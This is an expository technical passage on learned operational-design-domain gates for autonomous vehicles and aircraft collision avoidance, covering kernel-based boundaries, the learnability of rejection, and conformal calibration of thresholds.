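Christensen and colleagues designed their method with certification in mind, so the same records must always produce the same boundary, in whatever order they arrive. They published a first version in January 2026 and later revised it, mainly to set the kernel widths automatically.

The acceptable records $x_1, \dots, x_N$ serve as **anchor points**. Each has a **local affinity**, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

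$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

$\Sigma_i$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries determine how far the anchor's influence reaches along each axis. The **combined affinity** is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If each $\alpha_i(x)$ were the probability of an independent event, $\alpha(x)$ would be the probability that at least one of the events happens. One close anchor is enough to make $\alpha(x)$ high, and several fairly close ones can be too. The gate accepts $x$ if $\alpha(x) \ge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the **membership threshold**.

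The kernel widths come from the distances between neighbouring anchors. If $d_i$ is the distance from anchor $i$ to its nearest neighbour, each diagonal entry of $\Sigma_i$ is

$$\sigma_i = (\kappa - \lambda)\,e^{-\eta d_i} + \lambda$$

Engineers chose the constants in the first version. The revised version computes them from the median neighbour distance $\tilde d$, with $\kappa = \tilde d^2 \ln N$, $\eta = \gamma/\tilde d$ (where $\gamma$ is usually 1) and $\lambda = e^{-10}\kappa$. Kernels therefore become narrower as the data set gets denser. Within one data set, however, an isolated anchor gets a narrower kernel than a crowded one, because Christensen and colleagues consider the isolated anchor more likely to be an outlier.

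### Two test points and three anchors

Suppose the delivery vehicle has three records with two parameters, speed and water depth, rescaled to comparable units. Anchor A is slow driving on a dry street, at $(0, 0)$. B is faster driving on a dry street, at $(1, 0)$. C is slow driving through a deep puddle, at $(0, 3)$.

The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1 and 3, so the median is 1. This gives $\kappa = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\eta = 1$, and $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore. The widths are

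$$\sigma_A = \sigma_B \approx 1.10\,e^{-1} \approx 0.404, \qquad \sigma_C \approx 1.10\,e^{-3} \approx 0.055$$

The first test point, $P = (0.5, 0)$, is a dry street at medium speed. Its squared distance from both A and B is 0.25, so each contributes a local affinity of $e^{-0.25/0.808} \approx 0.734$. C is too far away to matter. The combined affinity is

$$\alpha(P) \approx 1 - (1-0.734)^2 \approx 0.93$$

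The second, $Q = (0.25, 1.5)$, is a shallower puddle at fairly low speed. It lies inside the triangle ABC, so the convex hull would accept it. Its local affinities are about 0.057 from A, 0.031 from B and almost 0 from C:

$$\alpha(Q) \approx 1 - 0.943 \times 0.969 \approx 0.09$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the gate accepts $P$ and refuses $Q$. The second decision may be a false refusal, since a vehicle that can cross a deep puddle slowly can probably cross a shallower one. But the method uses only distances, not physics, so $Q$ stays out-of-domain until there are records closer to it.

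### Shrinking kernels around known bad points

Engineers may also have a list of situations known to be out-of-domain. The algorithm finds the listed situation with the highest affinity and the anchor that contributes most to that affinity. It multiplies that anchor's widths by a factor below 1 and repeats until every listed situation has an affinity at or below a limit $\xi$, which must be lower than $\zeta$.

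Suppose the engineers rule out $P$, with a limit of 0.2 and a factor of one half. Halving a width squares the local affinity. Halving the widths of A and B three times each reduces $\alpha(P)$ from 0.93 to 0.16. But the kernels shrink in every direction, so other points lose affinity too. The affinity of slow driving through a film of water, at $(0, 0.5)$, falls from 0.79 to 0.08, and the gate now refuses it as well.

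### How well it works

Christensen and colleagues compared the method with others on domains of known shape. The scores below measure how well each method ranks in-domain points above out-of-domain ones across all thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. The Gaussian mixture represents density as a sum of a few bell-shaped clusters.

| Method | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five-parameter domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
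| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| One-class SVM | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ($k=5$) | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |

The kernel-based ODD scores almost the same as plain nearest-neighbour distance and is never the best. The case for the method is based on its repeatability, its handling of known bad points and its convergence theorem. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that it estimates density better.

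In the five-parameter domain, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of out-of-domain points because many distant anchors each added a little affinity. Useful thresholds can be very close to 1, so the software works with $\ln(1-\alpha)$ to distinguish affinities that would otherwise all round to 1. In tests on three of the artificial domains, including the five-parameter one, gates with conformally calibrated thresholds refused 93.6% to 99.8% of out-of-domain points.

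The main application is aircraft collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues studied two systems that use neural networks to advise pilots, one on climbing or descending and the other on turning left or right. They used 622,110 recorded states as anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tested each gate on a million points in and around its known ODD.

Precision, the share of accepted points that were in the ODD, was above 0.99 for both systems. Recall, the share of in-ODD points that the gate accepted, was 0.592 for the vertical system and 0.461 for the horizontal one at the calibrated threshold. The gates therefore refused about 41% and 54% of the in-ODD test points, although the calibration allowed only 10% false refusals. These rates can exceed 10% because that limit applies to situations that occur with the same frequency as in the records, while the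 test points covered the whole ODD, including parts with no recorded states.

More of the same data would not have helped much. At the most lenient threshold, 5,000 anchors gave the vertical system practically the same precision and recall as all 622,110.

The precision figures are less impressive than they look. Both known ODDs are boxes, so a range for each parameter can describe them exactly. Between 74% and 79% of the test points were inside, so a gate that accepted everything would have had a precision of 0.74 to 0.79.

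In a harder test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's domain, containing the states where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. On held-out points from this region, the false acceptance rate was 0.547 for the convex hull and 0.042 for the kernel method. When they added examples from the region as known out-of-domain points, the kernel method's rate fell to 0.0055. This is good evidence that the method can exclude a hazard that has already been sampled, though it doesn't show whether the method can exclude hazards missing from the examples.

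Some distances in this study were also too large, because the kernels treat bearing angles of −180° and 180° in the horizontal system as far apart even though they are the same direction. Records of aircraft approaching from 179° therefore do little to make the gate accept one approaching from −179°.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

With fixed widths, adding data can make the boundary worse, because each new anchor adds a little affinity outside the domain. In a two-dimensional test, the maximum distance that the accepted region extended beyond the true boundary grew from 1.0 to 3.4 units as anchors were added. With the revised method's automatic widths, that distance shrank to 0.1 units.

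Christensen and colleagues prove that, with these automatic widths, the volume on which the accepted region and the true domain disagree tends to zero as the number of anchors grows. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There are at least two parameters, and the true domain is bounded, with positive volume and a reasonably regular edge.
- The anchors are independent draws, spread uniformly over the true domain.
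- No kernels have shrunk around known out-of-domain points.

Consecutive readings from a vehicle are nearly identical, and most journeys cover the same few conditions, so the records are neither independent nor evenly spread across conditions. A vehicle waiting at a red light can produce thousands of near-copies of one record, which pull the median neighbour distance towards zero and make every kernel narrower. In one test, the region fitted to data with duplicates had an overlap of 0.685 with the region fitted to clean data, where 1 is a perfect match. Merging records that fell within the same measurement step raised the overlap to 0.936.

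The theorem also holds only in the limit, and gives no error bound for a particular data set. With $n$ parameters, the typical distance between neighbouring anchors shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$ as the number of records $N$ grows. Halving that distance takes 4 times as many records with two parameters and 128 times as many with seven.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge two broader limits. The method is sure to exclude an out-of-domain point only if it was given that point, and conditions with dense data may still be unsafe. If delivery drivers habitually took a bend too fast, there would be many records of it and the gate would accept it. Someone therefore has to judge the records before they become anchors, and the theorem does not cover that judgment.

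### When the input is an image

The methods above suit a handful of named parameters, but a camera image can consist of a million numbers. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) note in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* that training data are so sparse in such high-dimensional spaces that interpolation and extrapolation are hardly distinguishable.

The hull then has the opposite problem of excluding almost every new input. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. When $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier points unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d = 100$, that is roughly $10^{13}$ records.

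Designers therefore usually pass the image through a trained neural network, the encoder, which reduces it to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features, and draw the boundary in the space of features. The hull does not work there either. When Balestriero and colleagues used 30 of the 512 features from a pretrained network, only about 1% of new images fell inside the hull of a million training images.

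Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used four large pretrained vision models to extract features from city street images, then fitted boundaries to those features with methods that included a one-class SVM and a Gaussian mixture. On test images with changes such as fog and unfamiliar objects on the road, density models using these features detected the changes better than earlier methods did. Discarding the images that the monitor flagged also improved the results of a separate network that labels road scenes, so the boundary partly matched that network's model scope.

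An encoder discards some of the information in its input. If it gives a flooded street the same features as a wet one, no boundary drawn on those features can separate them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. A common distance measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

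Larger encoders reduce this loss slowly. Even with the largest model Li and colleagues tested, a classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images scored below 0.95 on a hard test set. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because their classifier was linear and a curved boundary might do better. Still, a real gate won't have the unfamiliar examples this classifier was trained on.

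Even when the features contain the necessary information, the gate may not use it well. Li and colleagues measured distance only along the most useful directions in feature space, which improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and in one test the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

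A better density model does not solve this. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, even though −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one. A wrong model centred far to the left would separate the two sources better. Separating them depends on how likely $x$ is under the unfamiliar distribution compared with the familiar one, and records of acceptable situations contain no information about the unfamiliar distribution.

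Using features instead of named parameters also makes the boundary harder to inspect. An assessor can question a record of 20 cm of water at 5 km/h, but not a list of 512 unnamed numbers. However, named parameters can miss important differences between inputs. If they leave out water depth, a flooded street can have the same coordinates as a wet one.

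## Can a system learn to reject situations it has never seen?

A refusal rule learned from records of acceptable situations can have a guaranteed false acceptance rate only if the learner also assumes something about how unacceptable situations differ from acceptable ones. For example, if a known minimum distance separates the two, the rule can have a false acceptance rate of exactly zero. However, engineers can rarely show that such a distance exists on real roads or in real airspace.

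In this section, acceptable situations are those that the training distribution can produce. Unacceptable (or out-of-domain) situations come from some other distribution, which nobody has sampled. The theory below does not cover errors the planner may still make in acceptable situations, such as mishandling a familiar street.

### What counts as learning

Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of acceptable situations and $D_{\text{out}}$ that of unacceptable ones. The learner receives independent samples from $D_{\text{in}}$ only. The finished gate $h$ then faces a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of situations is unacceptable, and its overall error is

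$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the false refusal rate and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the false acceptance rate.

The distributions $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are unknown to the learner, but the pair $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$ belongs to a known collection $\mathcal{D}$. This collection contains all the assumptions, and a stronger assumption leaves fewer pairs in it.

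Rejection is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if there is an algorithm and a number of samples $N(\epsilon, \delta)$ such that, for every pair in $\mathcal{D}$,

$$P\Big(R^\alpha(h) \le \inf_{h'} R^\alpha(h') + \epsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of producing a gate whose error is within one percentage point of the best possible. The same $N$ must work for every pair. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls this uniform learnability. It also defines a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the number of samples can depend on the pair as long as the algorithm eventually stops.

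### Why no rule works for every distribution

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 proofs that rejection is impossible to learn in several broad settings. The simplest is when the in-domain and out-of-domain distributions overlap.

Suppose the gate can detect only whether the road surface is glossy. Every flooded street is glossy, and so are 10% of acceptable streets. If a fraction $\alpha$ of streets are flooded, a gate that accepts glossy streets has an error of $\alpha$, and one that refuses them has an error of $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting is better when 1% of streets are flooded (0.01 against 0.099), and refusing is better when half are (0.05 against 0.5). The right choice depends on $\alpha$, and samples of acceptable streets contain no information about $\alpha$.

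The general proof also uses the fact that the learner's output does not depend on $\alpha$, which makes its average error linear in $\alpha$. If that error approached the best achievable error for every $\alpha$, the best achievable error would also be linear. It is 0 when nothing is unacceptable, because a gate can accept everything, and it falls to 0 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, because a gate can refuse everything, so a linear function would have to be 0 throughout. But with overlap, the best achievable error between these extremes is above 0, because a gate must treat identical inputs alike.

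Knowing $\alpha$ in advance removes this obstacle, as Garov and Chaudhuri point out, although the best gate will still make mistakes. Unlabelled readings from the deployment site can also help. Overlap may come from the gate's inputs rather than the world, for instance when an encoder gives a flooded street the same features as a wet one.

Fang and colleagues then assume that the distributions do not overlap. Their result depends on the VC dimension of the family of rules available to the learner, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide into accepted and refused in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of both kinds. Here it is part of the problem, because the training samples look the same whichever unacceptable situations the vehicle will meet later, so a single rule has to work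 for all of them. A family of finite VC dimension may be able to reject any one situation, but it cannot divide a large set in every possible way, so for some combination of situations none of its rules works.

For gates built from standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that non-overlapping distributions are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it is of no practical help because the number of possible images made of a million one-byte values has about 2.4 million digits.

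A more flexible family of rules does not solve the problem either. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when the gate can accept any set of inputs, non-overlapping distributions are still not learnable, even non-uniformly.

The same argument applies to a vehicle whose only parameter is speed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the records are spread evenly over this range. The vehicle may handle every speed, or its suspension may resonate in a very narrow band of speeds and make it lose grip. In the second case, the acceptable records never include speeds in that band. But if the band has a width of one millionth, 1,000 evenly spread records would miss it 99.9% of the time even if the vehicle could handle those speeds, so the absence of records there is no sign of danger.

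Let $\lambda$ be the learner's worst average error over all these possibilities. Any speed $y$ might be the bad one, and accepting it with probability $p$ would then cost $\alpha p$. So $p$ can be at most about $\lambda/\alpha$ for every $y$. But if the vehicle in fact handles every speed, this caution makes the gate refuse at least a share $1-\lambda/\alpha$ of acceptable situations, at a cost of $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$. That cost cannot exceed $\lambda$ either, which gives

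$$\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

A gate that accepts everything has an error of $\alpha$, which is 0.01 if 1% of situations are unacceptable. The bound is then 0.0099, so in the worst case a learned gate is barely better than no gate. The proof also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, since rules of the form "accept everything except one point" have a VC dimension of only 1.

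These worst-case results allow for danger to occur exactly where records are missing. Danger on real roads is not distributed so unfavorably, but a certificate has to state the assumption that excludes such cases.

### Accepting only what cannot be unacceptable

Garov and Chaudhuri describe a procedure that turns any such assumption into a gate. Given a set of records $S$, it considers every pair in $\mathcal{D}$ that could have produced them, and accepts a point only if none of those pairs could produce it as an unacceptable situation:

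$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \in \mathcal{D},\ S \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^c$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}$ is the support, roughly the set of points that a distribution can produce, and $c$ denotes everything outside it.

The true pair is one of those considered, so the gate never accepts anything in the true unacceptable support. Its false acceptance rate is therefore zero for any number of records and any $\alpha$. This result depends entirely on the true pair being in $\mathcal{D}$.

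The drawback is false refusals. If we assume only that the supports do not overlap, any point that is not a record could be unacceptable, so the gate accepts only exact repeats of its records. Stronger assumptions let it accept more points.

### Covering a domain with a known gap

Now assume that every acceptable situation is more than a distance $\tau$ from every unacceptable one. Nothing within $\tau$ of a record can be unacceptable, so the procedure accepts a ball of radius $\tau$ around each record and refuses everything else.

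Suppose the delivery vehicle has two parameters, speed and water depth, rescaled so that $\tau = 1$ and each parameter ranges from 0 to 10. With a single record at $(3, 2)$, a gate that accepts everything within a distance of 1 from that point and refuses the rest would make no false acceptances, but it would refuse nearly everything the vehicle can handle. More records reduce the false refusals, and the question is how many are needed to cover the domain.

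Squares of side 1 divide the domain into 100 cells. With six parameters instead of two, there are a million cells. Both counts are too low, because a record in one corner of a cell does not cover the opposite corner, which is 1.4 away in two dimensions and 2.4 in six. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore use cells of side $\tau/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ parameters. The diagonal of such a cell is $\tau$, so one record anywhere in it covers the whole cell. This gives 200 cells in two dimensions and 216 million in six.

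With $M$ cells, the gate can ignore any cell that contains less than $\epsilon/M$ of the acceptable probability, since all of these together contain less than $\epsilon$. Each remaining cell escapes $N$ independent records with probability at most $(1-\epsilon/M)^N \le e^{-\epsilon N/M}$. Adding up this probability over at most $M$ cells shows that the false refusal rate is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

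$$N \ge \frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 166,000 records in two dimensions and 480 billion in six. Collecting 480 billion records at ten per second would take about 1,500 years, and consecutive readings would not be independent.

The bound is conservative. The *average* false refusal rate is at most $M/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.72$, so guaranteeing an average of 1% or less takes about 7,400 records in two dimensions and 8 billion in six. Real journeys may also occupy only a small share of the cells, and empty cells don't count. Still, the largest data set that Christensen and colleagues used for their aircraft gates had about 622,000 records, far fewer than 8 billion.

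Halving the assumed gap multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. If engineers assume too large a gap, the balls can include unacceptable situations, and the theory then puts no limit on false acceptances. Extra records make this worse by adding more balls.

The calculation also works only if the acceptable region has a size limit. On an infinite line, points spaced $2\tau$ apart could be acceptable or unacceptable in any combination, and records near one point would provide no information about the others. Rejection is then learnable only non-uniformly, so nobody can state in advance how many records are enough. A size limit is easy to justify for physical parameters such as speed and water depth.

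### Smoothness and shape instead of a gap

Garov and Chaudhuri also look for assumptions that could replace the gap, and the table below lists their main results. The two rows on convex regions apply to two or more dimensions.

| Assumption | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known gap $\tau$ | Yes | If the region's size is bounded |
| No overlap, one smooth density | Yes | If the region's size is bounded |
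| No overlap, convex acceptable region | No | No |
| No overlap, convex region, acceptable distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

A density $f$ is "smooth" here if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^\gamma$ for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so it cannot jump. The unacceptable density is zero at every record, so if it is smooth, it must also be low nearby. The gate can then accept small cells that contain a record, though it will make a few false acceptances. If the acceptable density is smooth instead, it must be low near unacceptable points, so the gate accepts only cells that contain many records.

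Relying on smoothness can require a very large number of cells. Suppose the unacceptable density in the $10 \times 10$ domain can rise by at most 0.01 per unit of distance. (A uniform density over the whole square would be 0.01.) Keeping false acceptances below 1% then requires cells with a diagonal of about 0.01, which means about 2 million cells instead of 200. The smoothness constants also describe a distribution that nobody has sampled. One flooded street on a vehicle's daily route concentrates probability in one place, so the distribution has no smooth density.

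Other work makes assumptions about how unacceptable situations are distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if they are uniform over the space, ranking situations by the density of familiar data works as well as any method can. This supports the density methods in the previous section, but it is hard to see why floods and fallen cables would be uniformly distributed in a network's features.

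If the acceptable region is convex, the procedure reduces to the convex hull, which then has no false acceptances. The ring and the two discs on which the hull failed earlier were not convex. But even for a convex region, the hull may refuse almost everything. If 99.9% of acceptable situations lie exactly on the rim of a disc, the hull of any finite set of records touches the rim only at those records, so the gate refuses at least 99.9% of new situations.

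Learning can work well under stronger assumptions about shape. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from only acceptable examples when the true region belongs to a known family of shapes. The standard method accepts the closure of the records, which is the intersection of all shapes in the family that contain them. This is again the set of points guaranteed to be acceptable. A classical theorem, restated in the paper, shows that this method works exactly when the family of all finite intersections of the shapes has finite VC dimension.

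Boxes pass this test because an intersection of boxes is another box. The closure is the recorded range of each parameter. A box in six dimensions has 12 sides, and $\frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$ records are enough, by an argument like the one for cells. For the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, that is about 6,600 records, compared with 480 billion for the gap. But this requires the true region to be a box, and the region for speed and water depth is not one.

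Half-planes do not meet the condition, even though a straight boundary is one of the easiest things to learn from examples of both acceptable and unacceptable situations. Suppose the records lie around a circle. A straight line can cut off any single point of the circle, so any point between the records could be the unacceptable one. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that guaranteeing a minimum share of acceptable situations does not change the condition. A mild smoothness assumption on the distribution, however, makes every family of finite VC dimension learnable.

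The gate may also be required to have one of the shapes in the family, perhaps to make it easier to inspect. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, only an algorithm that makes random choices can learn some families. Such an algorithm would conflict with the requirement Christensen and colleagues set for their method, that the same records must always produce the same boundary. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a non-random learner exists. That result concerns enormous infinite sets of inputs, so it has no bearing on digital sensors. An engineer can avoid both problems by using the closure, whatever its shape.

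### Can an engineer justify a gap?

Sometimes the environment provides a gap between the situations a system handles and those it should reject. Suppose a warehouse robot handles boxes 20 cm tall and the only other boxes in the building are 30 cm tall. If its height sensor is wrong by at most 1 cm, the measured heights still differ by at least 8 cm. The gap lasts as long as the warehouse controls which boxes come in.

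Physics can also justify accepting unrecorded situations if the records include a safety margin. Suppose the delivery vehicle has stopped from 50 km/h with 5 metres to spare, braking at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or about 19.3 metres. From 56 km/h it would be about 24.2 metres, which uses almost all of the margin. Speeds up to 6 km/h above the recorded one are therefore acceptable if nothing else changes. More generally, if a record has a margin $m$, and the margin shrinks by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then everything within $m/L$ of that record is acceptable, which is all the ball-shaped gate requires.

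But grip can change. On ice, where the vehicle might brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes about 96 metres. If grip is not one of the gate's parameters, an icy street can have the same coordinates as a dry one, with no gap between them.

For most conditions in driving and flight, a natural gap between situations inside and outside the domain is implausible because vehicles usually leave their domain gradually. Water gets deeper, fog thickens, and an aircraft descends through its minimum altitude. The vehicle therefore passes through situations on either side of the boundary that are as close together as its sensors can measure. In the harder aircraft test by Christensen and colleagues, the states they removed also bordered directly on the ones they kept. Fang and colleagues describe it as an open question whether a system can reject situations just outside the domain.

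Engineers can create a gap by leaving a buffer. For example, they could train the gate only on water up to 10 cm deep and count water as unacceptable only from 20 cm. Between those depths the gate may accept or refuse, and the guarantee covers only the deeper water. This approach is sound for a parameter that the vehicle can measure, but it requires evidence that the planner can cope with depths up to 20 cm. It also requires engineers to know about the hazard, whereas a learned gate is most useful for hazards they have not listed.

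Camera images are harder still, because distance between images is a poor guide to danger. Suppose an image consists of a million brightness values between 0 and 1. If the sun comes out and raises every value by 0.1, the image moves a distance of 100. If a fallen cable changes 1,000 values by 0.5, the image moves only about 16. A ball large enough to include the sunlit image also includes the one with the cable. A radius below 16 would exclude the cable, but the gate would then refuse a familiar street whenever the light changed noticeably.

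A trained encoder may place the sunny street close to the clear street and the cable far from both. The evidence for this usually comes from benchmarks, which measure how well a detector separates one set of images from another. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because popular benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a geometric gap.

Published detection scores depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are used. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a nearest-neighbour detector scored about 91 on handwritten digits and on textures, but 74 on small photographs of objects and 73 on photographs of places. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods and found that the category of unfamiliar images was the dominant factor in performance, accounting for about 40% of the variation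 even when the most extreme category was excluded.

No list of test sets can be complete. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a proof that for every detector there is some unfamiliar distribution on which it does no better than guessing. A high score is therefore good evidence only about the images in the test and others like them.

Benchmark results are weak evidence for a gap, which is the *smallest* distance between any acceptable situation and any unacceptable one. Testing can only put an upper limit on that distance. If the closest unfamiliar image in a benchmark is 5 units from the nearest familiar one, the gap is at most 5 and could be zero.

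## What does a calibrated threshold guarantee?

Engineers can rarely show that a gap separates acceptable situations from unacceptable ones, but they can still bound one of the gate's error rates by using held-out cases to set its threshold. This method is called conformal calibration, and the bound holds for any score, even a useless one. It applies to false refusals if the held-out cases are acceptable situations, and to false acceptances if they are hazards, though only for hazards like those collected.

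In this section, acceptable cases come from the training distribution and out-of-domain cases do not. A hazard is a case that engineers have labelled unacceptable, usually because of its outcome.

### Setting the threshold from ranks

Suppose the delivery vehicle's engineers hold out 999 acceptable streets when fitting the boundary. The gate computes a familiarity score for each street, such as the affinity from the kernel-based ODD, and refuses situations with low scores. The engineers are willing to refuse 1% of acceptable streets, so they set the threshold at the 10th lowest of the 999 scores.

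If a new acceptable street is exchangeable with the held-out ones, all orderings of the 1,000 scores are equally likely. The new street then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest score, the same chance of having the second lowest, and so on. The gate refuses it only if its score is below the threshold, which means that it is one of the 10 lowest. The chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. (Ties can only reduce it.)

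With $n$ held-out cases and a budget of $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$, and

$$P(\text{the gate refuses a new acceptable case}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

A threshold exists only if $k$ is at least 1, so Christensen and colleagues require $n \ge 1/\varepsilon - 1$. A budget of 1% therefore needs at least 99 cases, and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999.

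### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 1% false refusal rate is an average over all the sets of 999 streets that the engineers might have collected. Once they fix the threshold, the gate has a single actual rate, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that this rate will not be exactly 1%.

If the streets are independent and no scores tie, the possible rates have a known distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short derivation. Replace each score by the share of all acceptable streets that score lower. The 999 scores become 999 random numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the gate's true false refusal rate is the 10th smallest of them. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean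 here is 1%, and the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n+2} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1001} \approx 9.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

The standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets produce a true rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 46% produce a rate above 1%. Christensen and colleagues tested their gates 20 times with a 1% budget and reported false refusal rates of 0.63% to 1.10%. The rates above 1% do not contradict the theorem, which controls only the mean rate, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes.

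An assessor approving one particular vehicle may want a statement about that vehicle's threshold. The engineers can provide one by setting the threshold at the 5th lowest calibration score instead of the 10th. The actual false refusal rate is then at most 1% for about 97% of calibration sets, but the lower threshold lets more hazards through. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found a similar effect in simulations, where methods with guarantees for the given calibration set detected fewer outliers on average.

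### Why acceptable cases give no bound on false acceptances

The derivation of the 1% bound on false refusals does not involve hazards. The bound holds whether flooded streets all score below the threshold or all score above it because the encoder gives them the same features as wet streets. Christensen and colleagues write that their guarantee "controls false exclusion only".

A stricter limit on false refusals can make false acceptances more frequent. Cutting the limit from 1% to 0.1% moves the threshold from the 10th lowest calibration score to the lowest, so the mechanism now accepts every hazard that scores between the two.

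Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, show that the share of failures a calibrated threshold detects depends heavily on the score it is applied to. They monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre, where the main failure is a dropped cable. They applied the same calibration procedure to eight scores, using only recordings of normal work. A world model's uncertainty detected 95% of failures, an autoencoder's reconstruction error detected 46%, and a measure of how smoothly the robot moved detected 25%. Random scores detected 26%. There were only nine failures, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

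A low false refusal rate also does not mean that most refusals are correct. Seo and colleagues calibrate UNISafe's uncertainty threshold on familiar data. They argue that transitions above the threshold can be reliably classified as out-of-distribution because familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This does not follow if unfamiliar transitions are even rarer than familiar ones that exceed the threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 streets with 20 floods, a 1% false refusal rate produces about 100 refusals of dry streets. If the gate also refuses 15 of the floods, floods make up only about 13% of its refusals.

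Mislabelled cases are a further problem because they can lower the threshold. Suppose 50 of the 999 "acceptable" streets were actually flooded and have the 50 lowest scores. The threshold, which is the 10th lowest score, then comes from a flooded street, and the gate accepts about 80% of similar floods. Its false refusal rate is practically zero, so it would do very well in a test on dry streets. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in real data, with fewer false alarms than the budget allows and less power to detect outliers.

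### Calibrating on hazards

To bound false acceptances, engineers hold out hazards instead. They find the $k$-th *highest* familiarity score among $n$ hazards, where $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$ and $\delta$ is the limit, and accept only situations that score higher. By the same argument about ranks, a new hazard that is exchangeable with the held-out ones is accepted with probability at most $\delta$. A 1% bound requires at least 99 hazards.

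In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tuned two warning systems this way. One warned drivers when another vehicle was about to come too close. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from a public driving dataset, its rate of missed warnings stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and its false alarm rate was well below 1%. The other predicted when a robot would fail to pick up an object. With a target of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful attempts.

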